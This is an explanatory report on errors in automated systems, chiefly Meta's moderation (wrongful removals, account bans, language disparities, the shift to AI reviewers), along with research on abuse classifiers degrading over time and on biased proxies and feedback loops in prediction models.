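In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. The Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA* describes it as eight photographs of symptoms with explanations underneath. Five showed uncovered nipples. Meta's software removed the post as nudity, although the Board later found that the company's rules allowed it under an exception for breast cancer awareness.

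After the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta restored the post about breast cancer symptoms and then asked the Board to drop the case. The Board refused, and in January 2021 it overturned the removal, which Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* also calls an error. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* quotes the Board's concern about a "lack of proper human oversight".

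This kind of error recurs because software that looks for nipples will find them in every picture like this one, and only the words show that the exception applies. Here the words were in Portuguese and inside the image, so the Board recommended that Meta get better at detecting text in images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* covers this change, which should help with pictures that contain the expected words but not with photographs without text.

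*InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* (Monteiro, Martins et al., 2021) said the removal was not an isolated incident and objected to the policy itself, which removed sexual imagery and nudity by default, with few exceptions. Meta still removed sexual imagery by default in 2026, so a health post that resembles it stays up only if the software or a reviewer recognizes that an exception applies.

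### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, Palestinian users complained that Meta was silencing them. That September, Meta commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organization that advises companies on human rights. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the results a year later in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

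BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed more Hebrew content that broke the rules. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. If speakers of each language wrote a million harmless posts, an Arabic classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts would flag 10,000 in Arabic and none in Hebrew.

BSR named other causes. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the Palestinian dialect. Meta also based its rules against praising terrorist organizations on its reading of American law. Those rules covered Hamas, which also governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break them when they discussed politics. A contractor's employee also blocked #AlAqsa, a hashtag referring to one of Islam's holiest sites, after taking terms from an American sanctions list that named the Al-Aqsa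 Brigade.

BSR's review found no intentional bias. The digital rights group Access Now saw the review as proof of what it had long said about Meta's treatment of Palestinian content. Both can be right, because a company can treat two groups very differently without intending to, by building a tool for one language first.

BSR made 21 recommendations. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out ten, partly carry out four and study the feasibility of six, and it declined to fund public research on counterterrorism law and platforms' rules. Meta has since built a Hebrew classifier, and in December, four and a half years after the violence, it published its final update on the recommendations (Meta, 2025). The update is weak evidence that the gap between the languages has closed, because the accuracy figures Meta now publishes are global averages.

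### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme and take other steps to reduce enforcement mistakes (Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*). It also used automation more selectively and concentrated on illegal activity and severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the United States had halved, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

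A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its software is no more accurate. If it used to remove 100 posts, ten of them wrongly, and now removes 50, five of them wrongly, it has halved its mistakes, but the share of its removals that are correct is still 90%. It also leaves up 45 posts that it would once have correctly removed. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50%. Mistakes fell by more than that, so accuracy in the United States probably improved too, although the two figures may not cover the same places and months.

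Meta said that the prevalence of harmful content stayed about the same in most categories, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook.

Later in 2025, Meta began to publish a better measure, the precision (PPV) of its removals. Meta's *Precision* explains that people recheck samples of the content Meta acted on. Sometimes two people judge the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Unlike the reversal rates YouTube published in 2020, precision does not depend on who chooses to appeal. The figures below come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Nightingale's article and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

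| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, July–September 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| Wrongful removals, July–September 2025 | more than 36.5 million | more than 16.2 million |
| Precision, end of June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from nearly 13% to about 8%, while Facebook's figure hardly changed. Between those measurements, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The system clearly got worse in use and then recovered, though Meta does not give the length of that period or the number of posts.

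### The account bans

Meta has published a precision figure for individual pieces of content but not for accounts. A wrongful ban usually does more harm than a wrongful removal, because the user can lose years of photographs, contacts and customers at once.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways to lose an account permanently. Most violations lead to strikes, which expire after a year, and Meta disables an account that collects too many. For the worst violations, including posting child sexual exploitation material, one occurrence can be enough. Meta also told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. Its only intermediate penalty there is to stop a user from broadcasting live. A single false positive for one of the worst violations can therefore permanently disable an Instagram user's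 account.

In 2025, users began to complain that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people complained over several months, and that more than 500 contacted the BBC. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas, wondered if she was banned over a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta never told her which post led to the ban. It restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case.

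Human review did not always correct wrongful bans. Instagram banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, in May 2025. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and upheld the ban. In late July, Instagram restored his account and apologized, saying he had done nothing wrong, but it banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

Other users doubted that anyone had read their appeals. In ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, one said that Meta rejected the appeal in less than a minute, hardly enough time for a person to look through an account.

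Hacking can also lead to wrongful bans. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes her case from a New York Times investigation. If the hackers posted the material, the classifier may have judged it correctly even though Meta banned the wrong person, and the removal would count as a success in a measure of content accuracy.

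### How many wrongful bans are confirmed

Meta has admitted much less than users allege. In June 2025, it admitted wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It has since admitted error in individual cases. Journalists have documented more cases, usually by asking Meta's press office about an account and reporting that it was soon restored. The first row of the table includes three people from an earlier BBC story, which The Announcer GH also published as *Instagram wrongly accuses some users of breaching child sex abuse rules*. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* supplies two of the cases in the second row and the latest signature count.

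| Evidence | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two BBC stories who got an account back, at least for a time | 7 | Meta reversed the ban |
| Users in the ABC7 and WMAR-2 stories | 4 | Meta reversed the ban |
| People who had contacted the BBC by August 2025 | more than 500 | mostly alleged |
| Public comments to the Oversight Board, largely about lost accounts | more than 750 | alleged |
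| Signatures on a petition about bans | more than 65,000 | alleged |

At least five of the seven people in the BBC stories had been accused of child sexual exploitation. A company might restore an account to end bad publicity, so a reversal does not quite prove a mistake. That motive seems unlikely here, because restoring a real offender's account would bring much worse publicity.

The confirmed cases are a minimum and give little indication of the total, because most people who lose an account never reach a journalist. The larger numbers, from complaints and a petition, are just as hard to use because some complainants may have broken the rules, the same person may have contacted both the BBC and the Board, and people can sign a petition without having lost an account. The evidence supports the conclusion that wrongful bans happened repeatedly over more than a year in several countries,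 and that ordinary appeals failed to correct some of them.

It is unclear whether the system got worse in 2025. A rise in complaints could come from less accurate software, more bans at the same accuracy, or publicity. Meta amended its child exploitation policy three times in the summer of 2025, but the first amendment was on 17 July, so these changes cannot explain bans in April and May.

In the Board's own 2026 case, by contrast, Meta failed to act on threats against a journalist until she complained to employees she knew. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of her with a bullseye over her face. Meta permanently banned the account after her complaint, and the Board agreed with the ban. A lower threshold for bans might catch more such accounts, but it would also lead to more bans of people like Lucia.

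The Board's normal rules do not let it hear appeals from people who have lost accounts, but Meta referred this case to it. The Board set out principles for account bans, including detailed reasons, a chance to appeal in writing and priority for human review in borderline cases. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Meta said it would respond in two months.

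### Replacing contracted reviewers with AI

By then Meta was already planning to use fewer human reviewers. In March 2026, it introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram worldwide and said it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company would cut back on contractors such as Accenture, which supply many of its reviewers. The new tools use large language models. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta set the sensible condition that the new systems would spread only after they "consistently perform better than our current methods".

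Accounts differ on how much people, rather than AI, will handle appeals. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that people would still play a large role in account appeals and in reports to the police. Constantin writes that Meta would give AI more power over appeals, and that it later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did this work. Both accounts could be true if software handles the first appeal and people review only a few difficult cases.

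Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, then for every 90 posts that staff remove correctly and ten they remove wrongly, the tools would remove 99 correctly and 8.7 wrongly. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%, a real but modest gain. Meta has not published enough about the test to show which posts, languages or kinds of violation it covered.

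Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. This is a fair response to claims that the new models caused those bans, but it does little to defend Meta's record, because the company was using the older tools when it denied in 2025 that it had a wider problem.

Meta also credits large language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the fall may come from a change in measurement, since Meta had said it would start using AI to measure prevalence in these reports. The figure also covers only nudity that the software missed, so it would be no higher if the new models had wrongly removed thousands of breast-cancer posts. Meta does not publish a precision figure for nudity, which would reveal such errors.

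Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Anyone who loses control of an account this way could be banned for what the hackers post.

### The "No Kings" suspension

On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a day of nationwide demonstrations. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, gives the time as about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but the group could not post until after 5 p.m.

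Meta called the suspension an error and at first linked it to accounts that post, share or comment very often. The next day it gave a different explanation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate, and Meta's security software classified this activity as a bot's.

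The software correctly detected that a machine was doing the reading, but the rule treated fast reading as a sign of a malicious account. That sign becomes less reliable as more ordinary organizations use AI agents, so if Meta keeps the same rule, it will probably suspend more legitimate accounts. An automated review identified the mistake within about an hour, far sooner than most of the people who contacted the BBC got their accounts back, but still too late for a group that needed the account that afternoon.

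### What a small error rate means

Meta's main defence is that its mistakes are a tiny share of the content it handles. In the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced. This figure helps show how moderation affects an average post, but most of those posts were never in danger of removal. About one in ten of the posts that Meta did remove was removed by mistake, and this rate is more useful for deciding how far to trust a removal.

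Even the first figure is consistent with many mistakes. The two platforms wrongly removed at least 52.7 million pieces of content in those three months, or more than 570,000 a day. If people produced 200 billion pieces in that time, the error rate was about one in 3,800. At that rate, if errors were random, someone who posted 1,000 times would have a 23% chance of at least one wrongful removal.

Bans for rare offences are harder to get right because innocent users far outnumber offenders. A hypothetical platform might have a billion accounts, of which 100,000 post child abuse material. If its software banned 90% of these and only one in 10,000 of the others, it would ban 90,000 accounts correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so more than half of the banned users would be innocent.

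Nobody outside Meta can calculate how many accounts it wrongly bans. Board member Michael McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts every year, many of them for legitimate reasons. If just 0.1% of one billion bans were wrong, a million accounts would be affected. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery involving children. An error rate of 1% in those removals would mean 6,350 false accusations.

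Errors also cluster on certain kinds of content. The software that removed one breast-cancer picture would tend to remove others like it, so the risk of wrongful removal was much higher for a health charity than for someone who posts pictures of food. A global average can hide such differences completely, as in this invented example.

| | Removals | Correct removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
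| Most users | 950,000 | 883,500 | 93% |
| A smaller language group | 50,000 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 908,500 | 91% |

The overall figure matches the one Meta reports for Facebook, yet half of the removals in the smaller group are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 removals might not reveal this clearly, because only about 50 would come from the smaller group and its estimated precision could be off by 14 percentage points. Meta would have to take a larger sample from that group and publish the result separately.

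Whether current errors are concentrated in this way is disputed. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta restored the accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. These cases show that such groups have wrongly lost accounts, but not that this happens to them more often than to others, since well-connected groups may get more press coverage. Meta could answer the question by having people check random samples of banned accounts and publishing the error rates by language, country and type of violation.

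## Abuse classifiers and changing language

An abuse classifier can get worse even if its operator changes nothing, because users keep changing their language. Several research teams have measured this by testing classifiers on text from different years, though almost always outside the platforms that use such tools.

### How words escape a classifier

New events bring new insults and new targets. A classifier trained in 2019 had no training examples of comments blaming a particular group for the pandemic. Old words also change meaning. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, trace everyday words such as "snowflake" and "karen" that became insults while keeping their harmless senses. Software that relies on a fixed list of banned words will miss the insult if the list omits "snowflake" and flag remarks about the weather if the list includes it. A classifier trained before the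 insult spread will treat every use of the word as harmless.

Most people who pick up a new word or meaning are probably not thinking about moderation software, but some are. Franzese and colleagues note that malicious users turn everyday words into coded insults to get past filters. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) calls deliberate evasion "algospeak" and defines it as altering a message so that people can still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to. Writers may respell a word, replace it with an emoji or agree on a code word. They adapt to the classifier, much as job applicants adapt to whatever gets them an interview. Retraining on recent posts can catch up with ordinary language change for a while, but it also gives writers who are evading the classifier a reason to change their wording again.

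Evasion has a limit, because a heavily disguised message is also hard for people to understand. Fillies and colleagues disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and at five strengths, then gave them to seven language models. The models generally handled altered spellings better than code words, which may look nothing like the words they replace. The study also used language models in place of human readers, so it doesn't show how much disguise people can see through. A group with its own slang can probably understand far more disguised language than outsiders can.

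### A German newspaper's comments

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) was an early demonstration that abuse classifiers become less accurate over time. The study used 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850. The data include these rejected comments, which collections copied from public websites usually lack.

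The researchers trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. One learned only from earlier comments, as a classifier in real use would, while the other learned from comments across the whole period, as in an ordinary random split. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine PPV and sensitivity into a single number, where 1 is perfect.

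| Month of test comments | Random split | Time-ordered split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| December 2019 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| January 2020 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| February 2020 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| March 2020 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| April 2020 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| May 2020 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| June 2020 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Over all eight months, the classifiers scored 0.632 on the random split and 0.590 on the time-ordered split. The average gap grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 once the pandemic began. Readers used the word "corona" 3,019 times in March and April 2020, but it did not appear in the older training comments. The classifiers relied on how often a comment used 3,000 common words and word pairs, so a word missing from the training comments did not affect how they classified it.

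The gap is better evidence of ageing than the fall in either column alone. The classifier trained on the random split also lost 0.12, although it had seen some pandemic comments. Two-thirds of its training comments were older than the test period, which may explain part of the loss. The later comments may also have been harder to judge, or the moderators may have changed their standards.

In a second test, Justen and colleagues divided the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. Performance could drop significantly within four months. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but hardly at all when they were older, perhaps because old names and topics keep returning to the news. Scores were especially low on the block from March to June 2020, so performance would probably drop less over four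 months in a quieter period.

The paper cites one earlier measurement for abusive language, by Florio and colleagues in 2020. The F1 scores of two classifiers trained on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 fell by 0.23 and 0.28 over six months of later tweets. One classifier was built on BERT, an early language model, so the problem also affects software that does more than count words.

### Twenty models and six years of Reddit posts

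*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having them label 3,000 English-language posts written between 2017 and 2022, from a Singaporean Reddit dataset. The models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a free tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. The table shows the F1 scores of four of the models for hateful posts.

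| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Estimated share of posts that were hateful | 50% | 38% | 33% | 32% | 30% | 29% |

Scores rose and fell from year to year, but over the whole period most models' scores fell for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones. But a drop in the share of hateful posts would produce the same pattern, and that share did drop. The model in the table's last row never correctly identified a hateful post. If it called every post harmless, its F1 for harmless posts is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is the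 share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%.

If GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in the share of hateful posts alone would have lowered its F1 for those posts from 0.76 to about 0.63. Its measured F1 was 0.60, so changing language explains at most a small part of the decline. The models' known training dates run to 2021 or later, so most of the posts were older than the models. The experiment shows that scores are unstable across years, but it doesn't show how a model handles language newer than its training data.

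A second experiment tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence used a term that had emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling", and the other used an older expression with the same meaning. Both sentences should get the same label, but six of the 20 models changed the label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% of pairs and Perspective in 3%. OpenAI's moderation service never changed its label, but it gave every sentence the same one, so a low rate is not always a good sign.

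Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples, texts collected because they fool a classifier, did not help with changing language. They compared four versions of one classifier that had gone through successive rounds of this training. The first version had an average F1 of 0.60 across the years, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for the later ones. It also changed its label least often when a new word appeared, in 3.5% of pairs compared with 5% to 6.5% for the later ones. Adversarial examples may be too unlike what people normally post to help.

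### What newer language models can do

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models recognize much more of the current slang. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. "Android", for example, can be an insult for someone supposedly low-grade. The table shows how many of 490 toxic sentences containing such terms each system caught.

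| | Toxic sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0% |
| Perspective | 6% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 17% |
| Alibaba Cloud's two services | 21% and 26% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% |
| Small Qwen2.5 model, trained for the task and able to search the web | 93% |

Baidu's service also caught none of the toxic sentences in a separate test with ordinary abuse, so new words do not explain every low score. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on ordinary abuse, which makes the gap between them more informative about the effect of new words. Gemini also flagged only about 3% of the harmless sentences that contained new terms.

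A language model's training data still ends at some date, which for the small Qwen2.5 model is October 2023. When tested on a phrase that became an insult after a television gala in February 2024, the model produced a false meaning. With web search, it found the right one. Search could therefore replace some retraining, but most of the small model's improvement came from the extra training itself. The model caught 62% of the toxic sentences before that training, 88% after similar training without search, and 93% after training with search. The test also favours search somewhat, because the researchers had used search results to decide which terms were toxic. A code word that only a small group understands might not appear in search results.

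In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. Without examples to learn from, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.51 on the tweets from 2015 and 0.91 on those from 2022. GPT-5 is newer than all the tweets, so this gap is not decay. The older tweets seem harder, since even a Llama 3 model trained on examples from every year reached only 0.64 on 2013, against 0.90 on 2022. That model did well on open hate but missed nearly all the hate that relied on sarcasm or historical allusion.

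Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Websites that still use Perspective will have to switch to another classifier, and their old thresholds may not suit the new classifier's scores.

### Services that miss hate and flag harmless posts

A classifier that covers the current vocabulary can still fail if it relies too heavily on particular words. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. One of their four datasets contains 33,000 real texts, many of which express hate through stereotypes and hints instead of slurs.

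| | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 22% | 55% |

Both kinds of error affected the same groups. The services missed veiled hate against LGBTQ people in particular, yet they also flagged harmless posts about them, including posts that used reclaimed slurs or replied to hate. In another dataset, only 200 of 400 texts about Jewish people were hateful, but Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

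Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "gay" and "jews" raised classifiers' scores regardless of what the writer said about the group. Hateful sentences without such words were more likely to go undetected. This fault was probably there from the start, but it also makes a classifier lose accuracy faster, because an attacker can invent a new name for a group and avoid the word the classifier depends on.

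Some misses come from the threshold rather than the model. On the dataset with the 400 texts, Perspective had an AUROC of 0.83, but at the threshold used, it missed 75% of hateful texts and flagged only 1% of harmless ones. The researchers recommend that vendors give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

### What fresh labels cost

Keeping a classifier up to date requires people to label recent posts, and most of those posts contain no abuse. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, a company that wanted 1,000 new hateful examples in one language would need to label about 143,000 random posts. This would take nearly 1,200 hours of work if three people each spent ten seconds on every post.

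Companies can save work by using an existing classifier to choose which posts to label. Bokaei and colleagues chose half of their tweets at random and half from across the range of a classifier's scores, and 31% of the combined sample was hateful. Justen and colleagues suggest labelling the comments that a classifier is least certain about. But a post with a new code word may get a confidently low score. Some random sampling is still necessary because people would rarely see such posts if the company labelled only high-scoring or borderline ones.

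Paying for new labels can be worthwhile even when a good language model is available. On the Persian tweets, Llama 3 scored 0.50 without training examples and 0.79 after training on Bokaei and colleagues' labels from all ten years. GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 0.68 without examples. Models trained on only one year did worse than the one trained on all ten, but they had a tenth as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether a company should keep its old data.

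When people already review posts, as at the German newspaper, their decisions provide labels at little extra cost. A platform that replaces these reviewers with software has to pay for labels separately or update its classifiers with less evidence.

### From test sets to live platforms

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the systems Meta and YouTube run. Most of them tested a frozen classifier on old text, whereas a platform can retrain its models, add new terms by hand and combine a text score with user reports or an account's history. These measures could make a live system much steadier than a frozen classifier. But people on a live platform can also see which posts disappear and change their wording in response, which the writers of archived posts can't do.

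Test sets also contain far more abuse than ordinary traffic. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which is roughly a classifier's PPV averaged over all possible thresholds. Publicly available models averaged 87% on sentences written to test particular skills, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because hateful tweets are so rare that a classifier that ranked the tweets at random would score only about 0.7%. The models also often ranked merely offensive tweets above hateful ones, and offensive tweets were much more common.

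These were not the platforms' own models, which outsiders usually cannot test. Tonneau and colleagues note that platforms' transparency reports leave out detailed performance figures or present them in ways that are hard to interpret. Meta's newer precision figures don't fill this gap because they don't count abuse its software missed. If a new insult spread and Meta's classifiers missed it, precision could stay the same.

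## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Six mechanisms recur, in different combinations, across the cases in hospitals, hiring and content moderation. In the table, "yes" means published evidence supports the mechanism. "Possible" means someone has alleged it, or it fits the evidence but has not been established. Changes that applicants or users make to their own writing count as adaptation, not as changed inputs.

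| Case | Wrong proxy | Changed inputs or base rate | Adaptation by the people judged | Feedback loop | Selective labels | Weakened human review | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | yes | possible | – | possible | possible | – | late discovery |
| The VA's risk score | possible | yes | – | – | – | – | decay |
| Kopanitsa's four clinical systems | – | yes | – | possible | – | – | decay |
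| ChatGPT Health | – | – | – | – | – | – | late discovery (within days) |
| Amazon's résumé software | yes | – | – | – | possible | – | late discovery |
| Workday's tools | possible | possible | – | – | possible | – | undecided |
| Tailored letters on Freelancer.com | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | decay |
| YouTube and Facebook in 2020 | – | possible | – | possible | yes | yes | decay |
| Meta's breast-cancer and language errors | – | – | – | – | – | possible | late discovery |
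| Meta's account bans | – | possible | – | – | yes | possible | undecided |
| Abuse classifiers tested across years | – | yes | possible | – | – | – | decay |

No mechanism has a "yes" in more than three of the eleven rows, and feedback loops have none. "Decay" also covers rather different problems. The VA's score still ranked veterans about as well as before, but its high-risk list became less useful. On Freelancer.com, employers' own way of reading letters, rather than an automated screener, stopped working.

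### A proxy that understated need

The best evidence on wrong proxies comes from another American risk score, because researchers had its inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this kind covered about 200 million Americans a year. The data came from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

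The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year without using race. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

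The score was good at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the predictions were about equally well calibrated for both groups. A more accurate cost predictor would have had the same problem.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

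They also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

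All three models look reasonable by the usual measures, but the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The score's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Epic's first sepsis label had a similar weakness, and Amazon's may have had one too. Hospital bills, antibiotic orders and past hiring all record what an institution did, which is only a rough guide to what patients needed or what applicants could do. In each case, the fault was there from the first day. The replacement label, a count of chronic conditions, is also a proxy because it misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. But Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney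 results at the same score, so the bias did not depend on how the researchers counted illnesses.

### When an alert changes the outcome

Even a good label can become misleading once staff act on the predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. An ordinary test averages a model's errors over a fixed distribution of data. Performative risk averages them over the data that result from using the model:

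PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from D(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *Z* for a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ for the size of the error. D(*θ*) is the distribution of people and outcomes that arises when an organisation deploys the model. Because ℓ and D(*θ*) both depend on *θ*, changing the model changes its predictions and also the data used to judge them.

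Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and the treatment prompted by the alerts prevents half of these deteriorations. Only 150 patients then deteriorate, so the measured positive predictive value is 15%, rather than the 30% it would have been if staff had ignored the alerts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

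If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model learns that such patients have a 15% risk. Suppose the alert threshold is 20% and staff treat only patients who set off an alert.

| | Predicted risk | Alert and treatment | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | yes | 150 |
| After first retraining | 15% | no | 300 |
| After second retraining | 30% | yes | 150 |

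The first retraining stops the alerts, which causes 150 more patients to deteriorate. The second restores the alerts, and the cycle starts again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview with the same main title, gives the condition as *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* is how strongly the data respond to the model, *γ* is how sharply the error rises away from the best parameters, and *β* is how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error. A hard threshold can violate this condition, because a small drop in a patient's predicted risk, from 21% to 19%, ends the treatment altogether. The swings in a hospital would be smaller, because real patients' scores vary and staff treat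 some patients without an alert.

Retraining can also settle on a misleading risk estimate. Suppose that the risk without treatment is 30%, and that staff give more treatment when the predicted risk is higher, so that the observed risk is 30% minus half the predicted risk. Successive models would predict 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, before eventually settling at 20%. That final model would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who took 20% as the risk without treatment would underestimate it.

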